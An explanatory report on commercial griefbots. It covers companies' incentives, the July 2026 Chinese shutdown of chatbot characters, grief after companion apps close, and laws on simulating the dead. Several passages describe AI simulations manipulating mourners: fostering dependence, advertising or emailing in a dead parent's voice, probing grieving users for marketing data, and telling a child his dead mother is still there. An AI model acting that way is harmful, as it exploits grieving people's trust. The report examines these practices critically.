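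HereAfter AI and Project December charge subscriptions or upfront fees, according to Michigan Public's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* (2025). The conflict of interest is clearest with a subscription. If a griefbot costs €50 a month, a widow who says what she needed to say and cancels after four months pays €200, but she pays €1,200 if she stays for two years.

The same arithmetic applies to all the customers together. If 10% of users cancel each month, the average user stays for ten months and pays €500. If the company cuts cancellations to 5%, the average user stays for twenty months and pays €1,000, without the company having to find any new customers. But if it improves the griefbot so much that mourners need it for less time, and 25% cancel each month, the average user stays for four months and pays €200. The company then needs two and a half times as many new mourners to earn what it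 earned at 10%.

A widow may use a griefbot for two years because she enjoys the conversations, as some people visit a grave for decades. But she pays the same whether she is content or unable to stop, so a company that looks only at revenue has no reason to find out which. Recommendations from people it had helped could make up some of the revenue lost when they leave.

When the donor pays in advance, the company's incentives depend on the contract's refund terms. If the company can keep the money after ending the service early, it saves on running costs by switching the griefbot off, but if it has to refund the unused years, it gains by refusing to switch it off. The donor, who is dead by then, can't complain or change providers in either case.

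### Dead people's data as capital

Öhman and Floridi argue in *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information* that the incentive to keep users talking goes beyond subscriptions. They coined the term "digital afterlife industry" for businesses that make commercial use of what dead people leave online. They sorted 72 services from 57 firms into four types: those that manage a dead person's accounts, send messages after death, host memorials, or re-create the person. Griefbots are the last type, but Öhman and Floridi find the same economic interest in all four.

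They borrow their argument from Karl Marx, who called machines and other capital "dead labour" because past work had produced them. A machine earns its owner nothing until living people work with it. Applied to the messages and photographs of the dead, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company earns nothing from a dead person's data while nobody uses it.
2. It earns money when living people pay for access, or when they spend time with the data and see advertisements.
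3. It therefore has an interest in getting the living to interact more with the dead.
4. People interact more with a version of the dead person that they enjoy.
5. The company therefore has an interest in offering that version, even if the person was different.

Because of the fourth step, Öhman and Floridi expect firms that show the dead accurately to lose customers to firms that don't. They support this step with the example of photographs that people in some countries put on tombstones, which usually show a happy moment and rarely the person's last days.

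Families choose those photographs without any company persuading them, though. The woman in the Fudan study who kept correcting her simulated father was also making him better than the real man on her own initiative. So companies may simply be selling mourners what they already want. But a company can also compare thousands of replies and keep whichever kind brings people back, whereas a family chooses a photograph once.

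Accuracy also helps sales in some respects, since a wrong greeting can spoil a conversation. A company's interests conflict with accuracy mainly where the truth is unwelcome.

Öhman and Floridi reasoned from incentives and a few examples, and didn't measure whether more profitable firms distort the dead more. They wrote before large language models, when re-creation firms were mostly unstable start-ups. One, Virtual Eternity, had closed after attracting only about 10,000 users. They also don't expect firms to maximise interaction in every possible way, because regulation and other factors also affect whether a business succeeds.

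### Three invented services

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska used three fictional services to explore how such incentives might affect particular families. They made up the services' names, slogans and sources of income but chose designs that were already technically and legally possible. The scenarios illustrate risks but are not evidence of how often such things happen.

In the first scenario, Bianca sees an advertisement for MaNana on Instagram seven years after her grandmother Laura's death. She can't afford the €50 monthly fee, so she accepts the free version with advertising. It begins with a trial of the premium service, so she is used to the griefbot imitating her grandmother's accent and typing errors by the time it recommends a delivery service. After that she sees it as a puppet of big corporations, and wouldn't enjoy it even if she paid to remove the advertisements. She wants to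 say goodbye to it properly, but MaNana only lets her delete her account, and keeps the griefbot.

The second service, Paren't, sells subscriptions for bereaved children. When eight-year-old Sam refers to his mother in the past tense, her griefbot corrects him, saying "Mom will always be there for you". Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska present this as an odd response that his father fails to notice, not as a sales tactic. But the company would probably lose a subscriber once Sam accepted his mother's death, so it would have little financial reason to fix the problem quickly.

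The third is Stay, which the dying Henry uses to leave a griefbot to his children. Its listed income is a one-time charge for making the griefbot and a monthly subscription from the people who talk to it. The subscription gives the company a reason to keep emailing Henry's son Simon, who won't subscribe if he ignores the link. It also helps explain why the company writes some of the emails in Henry's voice, since a message from his father would be harder for Simon to delete than one from a sales department.

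Spitale and Germani imagine an even more aggressive company that makes a griefbot of someone's grandfather without being asked, then offers it to the family for $9.99 a month. They credit the bioethicist Craig Klugman with comparing this to an amusement park that photographs people on a ride and tries to sell them the picture at the exit.

### What companies have done so far

Advertising in a dead relative's voice was still only a prospect when Michigan Public reported on it in August 2025, but advertisers had been using dead celebrities for decades. A 1997 vacuum cleaner commercial, for example, used manipulated film of Fred Astaire, who had died ten years earlier. James Hutson, an AI researcher at Lindenwood University, expects people to get used to advertisements in griefbots as they did on paid streaming services. Unlike the Astaire commercial, though, a griefbot could tailor its recommendations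 to what each user had recently confided in it.

Companies already earn money from mourning in milder ways. Öhman and Floridi note that people who visit a dead friend's memorial page on Facebook still see targeted ads. They also document upselling at Heavenote, a service that delivered messages after its customers' deaths. A free message could contain 30 seconds of video, and a premium one could contain ten minutes. Promotions for paid or referral options took up roughly a quarter of the screen. Heavenote advertised that a message "might be the single greatest thing" customers could do for the people who cared about them.

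The closest documented parallel to Stay's emails is the social network Eter9. Its users had AI agents, called Niners, that stayed active while their owners were offline or after they died. The company programmed the Niners to contact other users on their own. Öhman and Floridi note that an unsociable person's Niner would therefore be more outgoing than its owner had been. In this real case, a business interest changed a simulated character, but the Niners approached people who had joined the network, not bereaved relatives who had never signed up.

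Meta has patented a similar idea, a language model that simulates a user who is taking a long break or has died. It can answer posts and private messages or take part in simulated calls. According to Malwarebytes' *Meta patents AI that could keep you posting from beyond the grave* (2026), the patent was filed in November 2023 and granted on 30 December 2025. Camateros-Mann writes in *AI to Die for* that the training data could include the person's purchases and the advertisements they engaged with. The system would ask the person for permission, and they could, for example, let it learn from messages to friends but not from messages to family. That would give the donor a choice, but the friends who then heard from the simulation would also need a choice.

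In the patent, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued that the invention would benefit other users, whose experience suffers when someone stops posting. *Want to live forever?* (Munis, 2026) quotes his remark that the impact is "much more severe and permanent" if the user has died. The psychologist Elaine Kasket told Munis that this treats death as "an engagement problem". The rationale in Meta's own document is also very close to the incentive that Öhman and Floridi had described. But Meta says it has "no plans to move forward with this example", and companies patent many things they never build. Microsoft filed a patent application in 2017 for a chatbot based on a person's messages and posts, and later said it had no plans to develop it either.

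### The providers' own case

People in the industry told Michigan Public that they were repelled by the idea of using simulations of the dead to sell products. Alex Quinn, chief executive of the company that owns StoryFile, asked why he would want his grandmother "to say anything that's not authentic". He also argued that such advertising would put him off as a customer and harm the company's reputation. This commercial argument is serious because a griefbot company depends on people trusting it with private messages and recordings. In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's story, the company loses Bianca as a customer after a single advertisement.

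Quinn was nevertheless "absolutely interested" in other ways to combine griefbots with advertising, such as interrupting conversations with television-style commercial breaks or having avatars "probe for information" that advertisers could use, like the user's favourite athlete. Nobody would mistake a commercial break for the grandmother's own words. But if her avatar asks her grandson which team he supports, he can't tell whether the question is small talk or market research, and he is likely to answer his grandmother honestly.

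Providers can also point to satisfied customers. Freethink's *AI deadbots can keep "you" around after death* mentions glowing reviews on providers' websites and news reports in which most users seem to find the services worthwhile, but it also notes a lack of firm data on their effects. Companies choose which reviews to display, so the reviews show only that some people are pleased.

A better argument for charging mourners is that somebody has to pay for the computers. Öhman and Floridi cite a survey in which people were more willing to let non-profit organisations than businesses manage their data after death. But a non-profit would also need money to run a language model for years, and it could close if donations ran out, just as a company can close if it loses its customers.

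### Who may switch a griefbot off?

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose two procedures. An "opt-out protocol" would let a user stop using a griefbot at any time, in a way that offers some closure. A "retirement protocol" would shut down the griefbot itself, either when the data recipient who had it made asks or after a long period without use. They mention Google's policy of deleting accounts after at least two years of inactivity as a model, but do not specify how long the period should be. They also cite Katie Gach and Jed Brubaker's proposal to treat the deletion of a dead person's profile as a community ritual, as a possible form for the farewell.

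These procedures would have let Bianca end her grandmother's griefbot and let Rebecca stop talking to the griefbot of her father, Henry. They are less clear about who could retire a griefbot that the donor made himself, like Henry's. If Rebecca wanted it gone but another relative still found it comforting, opting out would protect her without ending it for anyone else.

Automatic retirement also conflicts with the subscription model. Someone who pays every month but never logs in costs the company little, and retiring the griefbot would end the payments. A company that charged a one-off fee would save money under the same rule, and might be tempted to set the inactivity period too short for a family that only wants to hear the voice on anniversaries.

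People who want to leave a griefbot may want different things. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that providers explain each option for leaving separately, because one option rarely achieves what the others do.

| What the user does | What stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels payment | The charges | The griefbot and its data on the company's servers |
| Pauses the griefbot | Messages, prompts or the voice | All the data, and possibly the charges |
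| Exports the material | Nothing | Copies of letters, recordings or chats, usually without the software that produced the replies |
| Transfers control | The previous holder's control | The griefbot, in the hands of someone who should have been able to decline it |
| Deletes the griefbot | The conversations | Backups, public copies and whatever other people saved |

Even a complete export, which few providers clearly offer, saves only part of what the user had. The files may contain everything a father wrote and everything his griefbot said, but the griefbot's replies also depended on the company's language model, its search software and perhaps a cloned voice. Without these, his daughter can read the transcript but can't continue the conversation.

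### The Chinese shutdown of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, a very large number of people faced these problems at once. ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba's rival chatbot, Qwen, had let users create characters with their own personalities. Most known cases were imaginary partners, fictional heroes and the like, but The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* reports that some users had recreated dead relatives, and that some had uploaded recordings of the relatives' voices. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) also lists recreations of the dead among the companions that people lost.

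New rules on humanlike AI services were to take effect on 15 July. Tencent removed the user-made characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, and in early July ByteDance and Alibaba announced that theirs would go too. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* describes how differently the two companies handled it:

- Alibaba disabled Qwen's humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and its wider agent services on 15 July. It told users that they would lose their settings and past conversations at shutdown.
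- ByteDance stopped Doubao's characters from replying on 15 July, but let users view the settings and old conversations until 15 October. It advised them to take screenshots or export the text.

The Next Web and Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* both report that only Doubao offered the three-month period, though an early TechNode report described it as if it applied to both apps. ByteDance said that after 15 October users would no longer be able to see or recover the data in the app, and that it would handle the data under its privacy policy. ByteDance did not quite promise to erase the data, so a user could lose access to a dead parent's uploaded voice without knowing whether the company still had a copy.

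Neither company offered a way to carry a character's accumulated memory into another product. ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could rebuild a character from a description and saved text. But Doubao and Maoxiang don't share servers, and users told Sixth Tone that the copies were disappointing. One of them, Tang, who wrote stories with her characters, gave up because Maoxiang had ads and its AI easily fell out of character.

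Nobody has published how many griefbots have ended. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026 and Qwen had 167 million, but most of those users may never have made a character. The only count of characters dates from 2024, when ByteDance said that users had created more than 8 million on Doubao, which then had 26 million monthly users. That count does not separate simulations of dead people from other characters.

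The Fudan study gives a better idea of who the shutdown may have affected. Seventeen of its 26 participants had used Doubao, two of them for two years. Li and Lan don't say how many had used the character feature, and some may simply have asked the ordinary chatbot to play the part. One of the seventeen, S17, had reproduced her grandmother's voice from old recordings, which Li and Lan describe as a slow and technically complicated process. She called the griefbot "a crutch" that could support her for a moment. The study came out before the shutdown, so it doesn't cover whether she lost the griefbot or, if she did, how she managed.

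Of the users in the press reports, a woman surnamed Chen is in the situation most like a griefbot user's. She told Sixth Tone about a character she had based on her ex-boyfriend, who is still alive. She had given it recordings of his voice and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it since the previous November. It let her say things she had held back, but it was more attentive than he had been, and she came to value it more than her memories of their real relationship. She felt it made her cling to the past. Yet when it stopped, she grieved, tried to move it to Maoxiang and paid for another imitation elsewhere. She said she would be "very willing to pay" if Doubao brought the feature back.

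Chen's story supports the worry that such a chatbot can keep a person stuck in grief, and it shows why that could be profitable, but it doesn't show that ByteDance wanted to keep her as a user. The Star reports that the rules barred virtual intimacy services for minors but still allowed humanlike characters for adults, so the companies could have kept those characters if they had been willing to supervise their use. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that closing them let the platforms stop spending resources on high-risk, low-return characters. Doubao had been largely free, and ByteDance had recently begun charging up to 500 yuan (about $74) a month for coding and office tools. Maoxiang's subscription costs 25 yuan.

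In this case, large companies seem to have ended mourners' conversations partly because the conversations didn't bring in enough money, whereas most criticism of the industry concerns companies that prolong them for profit. People who use a griefbot inside a free general chatbot may not face pressure to renew a subscription, but they can lose the griefbot when the company changes its priorities, and they have no contract like Henry's to enforce.

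### When the money runs out or the model changes

Regulation is a common reason for such losses, but there are several others. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases of companies closing, restricting or changing AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulation played a part in 15 of them, commercial or organisational reasons in 11, and technical development in 5, with some overlap. They don't claim to have found every case.

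A bankruptcy can leave users worse off than Doubao's were. ByteDance stayed in business after July, could afford to keep an archive online for three months, and had another app to offer. Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, shut down when a funding round collapsed. Do and colleagues cite a study of this case, which found that the abrupt ending burdened families emotionally and technically. A bankrupt griefbot company might have nobody left to answer a request for a father's recordings. Setting aside money for a final export would help, particularly if donors have paid for twenty years.

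When a provider changes the model behind a griefbot, the griefbot may no longer talk like the same person. Users of Character.AI complained that a new model made their characters repetitive and unlike their former selves. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some Replika users described their companions as "lobotomized" when the company removed erotic role-play in 2023. A daughter might notice that her father's griefbot has become colder. All his messages would still be there, but exporting them wouldn't bring back the old model. Unless the company told her that it had replaced the model, she could think the change reflected something about her father.

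### Grief after a companion chatbot closes

Research on these losses concerns companion chatbots in general, whose users mostly invented the character or took it from fiction. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users. Most described a complex emotional loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) summarises Banks's further finding that people who thought the companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app grieved for it as irrevocably dead.

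Do and colleagues looked for such reactions in about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities affected by 19 of their 30 events, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They also tracked three unrelated communities to allow for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the changes. Reactions tended to be worse when a change cut off the ways people had maintained the relationship. On several measures, they also tended to be worse when the company offered little help with the transition.

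These results cover only two weeks of community posts and don't show how individual users fared. People may also post more about distress when others around them do. More direct evidence comes from an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, in which warning people before an immersive AI conversation ended reduced their sense of loss compared with ending it suddenly, especially among those who were more attached.

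How a company should use the warning period is less clear. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 Reddit posts in depth and found that people who thought a loss was reversible tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to repair it. Those who saw it as final were more likely to reflect and move on, and people who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. Posts can't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, but the pattern fits the case of Li, a 24-year-old student. She told Sixth Tone that she had spent a last day with her Doubao character going over shared memories. She promised to find him again, then searched for traces of him on one platform after another.

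This finding complicates the demand that companies let users take a character elsewhere. Portability protects people from a company's decisions. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should offer ways to mourn, save memories and migrate characters. But if mourners can always rebuild a character, some may never stop doing so. A company could give every user the letters, recordings and transcripts as keepsakes, and let the user decide separately whether to move the griefbot or say goodbye to it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed any kind of ending.

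Losing a griefbot may also differ from losing an invented partner. The user has already lost the person it imitates, so its end could feel like a second death, or it could relieve someone like Rebecca, who felt too guilty to stop. Researchers could have learned which reaction is more common from the Chinese shutdown if they had measured users' grief before July. People who choose to stop differ from people who don't, but the shutdown largely avoided that problem because it cut off users regardless of how well they were coping.

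## What does the law require?

Many laws apply to some part of a griefbot, but the people who drafted them were mostly thinking of film actors, account holders or lonely teenagers. The rules that were about to take effect when ByteDance and Alibaba closed their users' characters in July 2026 do not mention the dead, and neither does California's law on companion chatbots. The European Union's main data protection law deliberately excludes dead people. Pacheco da Silva's *Who Owns the Dead* describes the market in posthumous identities as operating in a "regulatory vacuum", because the law of personality rights was designed for living people. That description is slightly too strong, given the laws that do apply.

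The relevant laws protect the dead person's likeness (their name, face and voice), the dead person's data (the messages, photographs and accounts they left) or the living user. A griefbot that only writes texts in a father's style has no face or voice, so most likeness laws don't cover it. His data may also be unprotected, depending on the country. Lawmakers have recently focused most on the user.

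### Rules that protect the user

China has the most detailed rules. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction. A commercial griefbot fits that description well. A service that only looks up facts in a dead person's archive might not be covered, since the Measures exclude question-answering tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction.

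The full text is available in a Japanese law firm's translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). These are the articles that matter most for griefbots:

| Article | The provider's duty | Likely effect on a griefbot |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | Not to pander to users so that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer; not to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service | It should not compete with a widow's friends for her evenings |
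| 14 | Not to offer minors virtual relatives or partners | A child may not have a simulated dead parent |
| 16 | To let users copy and delete their chat records | Users can keep the conversations, but have no right to move the character elsewhere |
| 18 | To tell users that they are dealing with AI, and to remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use | It cannot pass for a living person |
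| 19 | To stop promptly when the user asks to leave | It may not plead with the user to stay |
| 20 | To announce a shutdown in advance, or promptly if that is impossible | Users get notice, but no minimum period |
| 21 | To handle complaints from users and the public, with a stated deadline for replying | A relative who has never used it can complain |

Article 8 forbids pandering that induces dependence and damages the user's real relationships, so a provider could argue that it doesn't cover a widow who talks to a griefbot of her late husband every night but still sees her friends. Article 10 partly closes this gap by forbidding providers to make addiction a goal of the service, but a regulator would have to show that addiction was the company's goal.

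In the translated text, the two-hour reminder applies to anyone who keeps using the service for more than two hours. Users who seem dependent should also get pop-up reminders that the replies come from AI, but that requirement is in a separate sentence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) instead present the two-hour reminder as a measure for users who show signs of dependence.

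Parents can consent to other human-like services for children under 14, but Article 14 makes no exception for parental consent to virtual relatives. In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's hypothetical case, the father of eight-year-old Sam arranges a griefbot of the boy's dead mother. He could not legally do this through a Chinese provider. The article doesn't define "virtual relative", but it would be hard to argue that the term excludes a simulation of a child's real dead mother.

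The December 2025 draft would have barred providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives or particular acquaintances, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons' commentary *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), but the agencies dropped this ban from the final text. Article 15 only requires providers to guide elderly people towards healthy use, warn them prominently of risks, and respond to their questions and requests for help. Article 6 encourages companionship services for them. Under the final text, a 75-year-old widow can talk to a simulation of her husband through a Chinese provider, whereas the draft would have allowed this only for younger users, such as her 45-year-old daughter.

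A case from the month the final text came out shows what the ban might have prevented and what the other rules still prevent. AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) describes a video, widely shared in China, of an elderly woman on a video call with an avatar of her son. She didn't know that he had died in a car accident. Her family had ordered the avatar from a company named Super Brain, whose founder called it a "well-intentioned lie" and said the company always gets the family's consent. If a company provided this as a continuing service today, Article 18 would require it to tell the mother that she was talking to AI, which would end the lie. But another Super Brain customer, 47-year-old Zhang Xinyu, knows that her father is dead and says talking to his avatar makes her feel "fully recharged". The final rules let her keep talking to it. Disclosure seems a better basis for the rules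 than age, although it helps the elderly woman only if she understands the label.

The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harmed someone's life or health. The authorities can also stop the service, which matters much more to a large company than the fine. Paperwork may be the heavier burden for a small griefbot company, because it has to submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator at launch, and app stores have to check that it did.

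The Measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover someone who runs a griefbot of his father on his own computer for himself. Latham & Watkins also think the Measures are unlikely to extend to foreign providers.

California and New York regulate companion chatbots more lightly. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Most subscription griefbots would qualify. According to King & Wood Mallesons' summary, operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators who know a user is a minor must also give a reminder at least every three hours. The law doesn't stop a child from talking to a simulated parent. Users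 injured by a violation can sue.

The suicide protocol could be unusually hard to apply to griefbots. A widow who writes "I want to be with you" to a simulation of her husband may be expressing ordinary grief or suicidal intent. A filter built for general companion apps may miss the suicidal intent, or send a crisis message every time a mourner says she misses someone.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has a narrower definition, covering only chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A griefbot that only answers what the user asks might not be covered. One that asks a grieving woman whether she is looking after her heart, as a griefbot in the Colorado study did, is much more likely to be, provided it also remembers their earlier conversations. Operators have to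 tell users that they aren't talking to a human, repeat this every three hours in a long conversation, and have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal intent.

Neither state's law would normally apply to a son who builds a griefbot at home and is its only user, because he isn't offering a service to anyone else. If he uses a company's app, the laws protect him by placing duties on the company.

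In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act did not change it, and was mainly about high-risk systems and giving existing generative AI systems longer to add machine-readable marks. A son who uploaded his father's messages knows he is talking to AI, but his children may not know this if he hands them the phone.

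The Act's separate labelling duty for deepfakes fits these chatbots poorly. It covers images, audio and video but not text chats, and it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. The definition also refers to content resembling "existing persons", and it is debatable whether that includes dead people. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI practices that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list grief.

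European rules could become stricter. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, reports that members of the European Parliament are pushing to classify AI companions as high-risk, and that Italy's data protection authority has already fined the companion app Replika €5 million. Like the Chinese and American rules, these measures are meant to protect the living user, and none of them addresses whether the dead person wanted to be imitated.

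### Rules that protect the dead person's likeness

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued the most direct official statement on griefbots so far, a 24-article Opinion on how courts should decide disputes about AI. According to the state broadcaster's report, 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), if someone uses AI to make or use a digital likeness of a dead person without authorisation, and this infringes the dead person's name, image, reputation or similar interests, the close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code. That article gives the right first to the spouse, children and parents, and to other close relatives only if there are none of these.

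The Opinion creates no new statute. China has no general AI law, according to the court's announcement (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026), so the judges based the Opinion on existing law. Strangers made a synthetic video of the late singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans, and the Opinion's article on the dead would clearly help parents like his.

The rule would help less in a family dispute, because it requires authorisation but doesn't specify who can give it, or whether one child can authorise a likeness that another opposes. Making an identifiable likeness of a living person without consent, and using or publishing it, is in itself an infringement, but for a dead person the relatives have to show that the likeness infringed that person's interests. A private conversation may well not infringe them, and a chat without face or voice may not involve a "digital likeness". Because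 the rule makes only some resurrections illegal, *以人为本智能向善* (2026), in the court's own newspaper 人民法院报, goes too far when it lists "AI resurrection of the dead" among illegal acts such as doxxing.

Providers can also become liable if someone notifies them that their system has generated infringing content and they fail to act in time, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Someone threatened with harm that would be hard to repair can ask a court for an injunction. Xinhua's example is a living victim of a sexual deepfake, and it is less clear whether relatives could quickly get an injunction on behalf of a dead person.

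China has also proposed a second set of rules that would go further. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on "digital humans" on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May, but it does not appear to have issued a final version since. According to 段 and colleagues, the Interim Measures cover how a chatbot treats people, while the digital-human draft covers whose identity it takes on. They say the draft's additions include rules on using the personality interests of the dead, but they don't give the wording.

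China's draft measures on digital virtual humans would require a person's separate consent before anyone used their sensitive data to build a digital human. The provider would have to cancel the digital human if that person withdrew consent, which a dead person cannot do. A "digital human" label would have to stay on the screen throughout. But Xiangxiang Ma's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) quotes a definition that requires a simulated human appearance. Super Brain's video avatars fit that definition but a text-only griefbot would not, so a family could avoid these rules by using text alone.

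American likeness laws grew out of the entertainment business, and most private griefbots fall outside them.

- **California's AB 1836**, in force since January 2025, makes it unlawful to put a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without consent. The rights holders can claim at least $10,000. But a deceased personality is someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it. An ordinary father had none. Even an actor's text griefbot would escape, because a replica has to reproduce a voice or a visual likeness.
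- **California's AB 2602**, which took effect at the same time, protects performers who sign contracts. A clause that lets a company replace someone's work with a digital replica is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. This has nothing to do with a son and his father's old messages. It could matter if a studio later tried to build a commercial griefbot of an actor on the strength of a vague contract.
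- **New York's Civil Rights Law, section 50-f**, protects dead performers against unauthorised digital replicas, and protects people with commercially valuable identities against use in advertising and on products, for forty years after death. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in December 2025 that strengthened the requirement to get consent from heirs or executors. A private griefbot of someone who never performed for a living is outside the rules on replicas, though using a well-known person's voice to sell subscriptions could bring a provider under the rules on advertising.

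The NO FAKES Act would change this by giving every American, famous or not, a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The right would last for ten years after death, and heirs could extend it to as many as seventy if they kept using the voice or likeness publicly. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it appears not to have become law. If the present Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it, they will have to reintroduce it. The bill is aimed mainly at people who publish replicas and at products designed primarily to make unauthorised ones, so a company selling cloned voices of the dead would have reason to worry about it, but someone exchanging texts with a simulation of his father would not.

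Denmark has proposed something similar through copyright law. The government's bill would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as their face or voice, with the public without consent. The protection would last until fifty years after the person's death. The proposal's planned start date was 31 March 2026, so a Danish family should check the current Copyright Act before relying on that date. Because the bill concerns sharing with the public, it would not apply to a griefbot that stayed on one person's phone.

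Italy's 1941 copyright law requires the consent of the spouse and children before anyone exhibits or sells a dead person's portrait, or makes their confidential letters public. If the family members disagree, a court decides, and it must respect any wish the dead person put in writing. The law wasn't written for chatbots and mainly covers material shared outside the family, but it establishes who decides when the children disagree, which the Chinese court's Opinion doesn't.

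### Rules that protect the dead person's data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives living people rights to see, correct and erase the data organisations hold on them. Recital 27 excludes the dead and lets each member state make its own rules for their data. So how well the law protects a dead person's messages depends on where the company and the family are.

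French law starts from the dead person's wishes. Under Article 85 of the Data Protection Act, people can leave instructions on what should happen to their data after death and name someone to carry them out. Instructions given to a particular company need specific consent, and accepting its general terms isn't enough. This helps guard against griefbot clauses buried in a social network's terms. If the dead person left no instructions, the heirs can obtain data needed to settle the estate, including digital family mementoes. They can also ask companies to close the dead person's accounts and stop processing the data. Disputes between heirs go to court.

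In Italy, Article 2-*terdecies* of the privacy code lets someone exercise a dead person's GDPR rights if they have an interest of their own, act to protect the dead person, or have family reasons that deserve protection. For online services, people can forbid this before they die by giving the company a written statement. Several relatives can qualify at once, and they may want opposite results. For example, a daughter could ask for her father's recordings to build a griefbot, while her brother could ask the company to erase them.

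Denmark applies data protection law for ten years after a person's death, so a company needs a legal basis to process the person's data during that time. The law doesn't by itself determine which relative may speak for the dead person.

Article 49 of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also covers the data of the dead. Close relatives can consult, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the dead person arranged otherwise. Because the interests must be the relatives' own, a woman who objects to a griefbot of her father only because he would have hated it might have to present her objection as an interest of her own.

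The United States has no general right to erase a dead person's data. Most states have adopted versions of a uniform act on digital accounts, which mainly determines what an executor can get from a company such as Google or Meta. The executor can normally get the content of emails and private messages only if the dead person agreed, for example in a will or an account setting, or if a court orders it. This can stop a relative from collecting a father's whole archive, but it doesn't affect the messages he sent to his children, which are already on their phones.

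A dead father's messages usually contain information about living people, whom the GDPR protects. If a family group chat is used to build a griefbot of him, his daughter's messages in it are her own personal data. She can ask the company to erase them or stop using them, whether or not she has any right to act on his behalf.

All these data rules have a large exception for private use. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, and the Chinese law has a similar exemption for personal and family affairs. These exemptions cover a relative who assembles the archive at home, but not the company that hosts it once it's uploaded.

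### A son builds a private griefbot, and his sister objects

Suppose a widowed father of two adult children dies without leaving any instructions. His son uploads the family group chat and some voicemails to a subscription service, which makes a griefbot with a cloned voice. Only the son talks to it. The daughter is sure their father would have despised it and wants it deleted.

The table lists who could take action over a griefbot run by a company and what each of them could do. It also notes which laws cover only publication or only people whose identities have commercial value.

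| Place | Who can authorise it | Who can object for the dead person | Who can have material deleted | Where to complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Unsettled: the court's Opinion requires authorisation without naming who gives it | Spouse, children and parents, if the likeness infringes the dead person's interests | The user, for chat records; close relatives, for the dead person's data | The provider, which has to take complaints from anyone; the courts |
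| California | For commercially valuable people, whoever holds the rights; for others, no rule | The same rights holders | No general right over a dead person's data | The courts, for users injured by a breach of SB 243 |
| New York | For performers and commercially valuable people, heirs or executors; for others, no rule | The same people | No general right over a dead person's data | The attorney general, under the companion law |
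| France | The dead person, through instructions on their data | Whoever the instructions name, otherwise the heirs | The same people; living people for their own data | The data protection authority; a court if heirs disagree |
| Italy | For publishing portraits or confidential letters, spouse and children; for private use, no specific rule | Anyone with an interest of their own, a protective purpose or good family reasons | The same people, unless the dead person forbade it; living people for their own data | The data protection authority; the courts |
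| Denmark | Under the bill, the person imitated, for public sharing | Unsettled | Data law covers the dead for ten years, without naming a relative; living people for their own data | The data protection authority; the courts |

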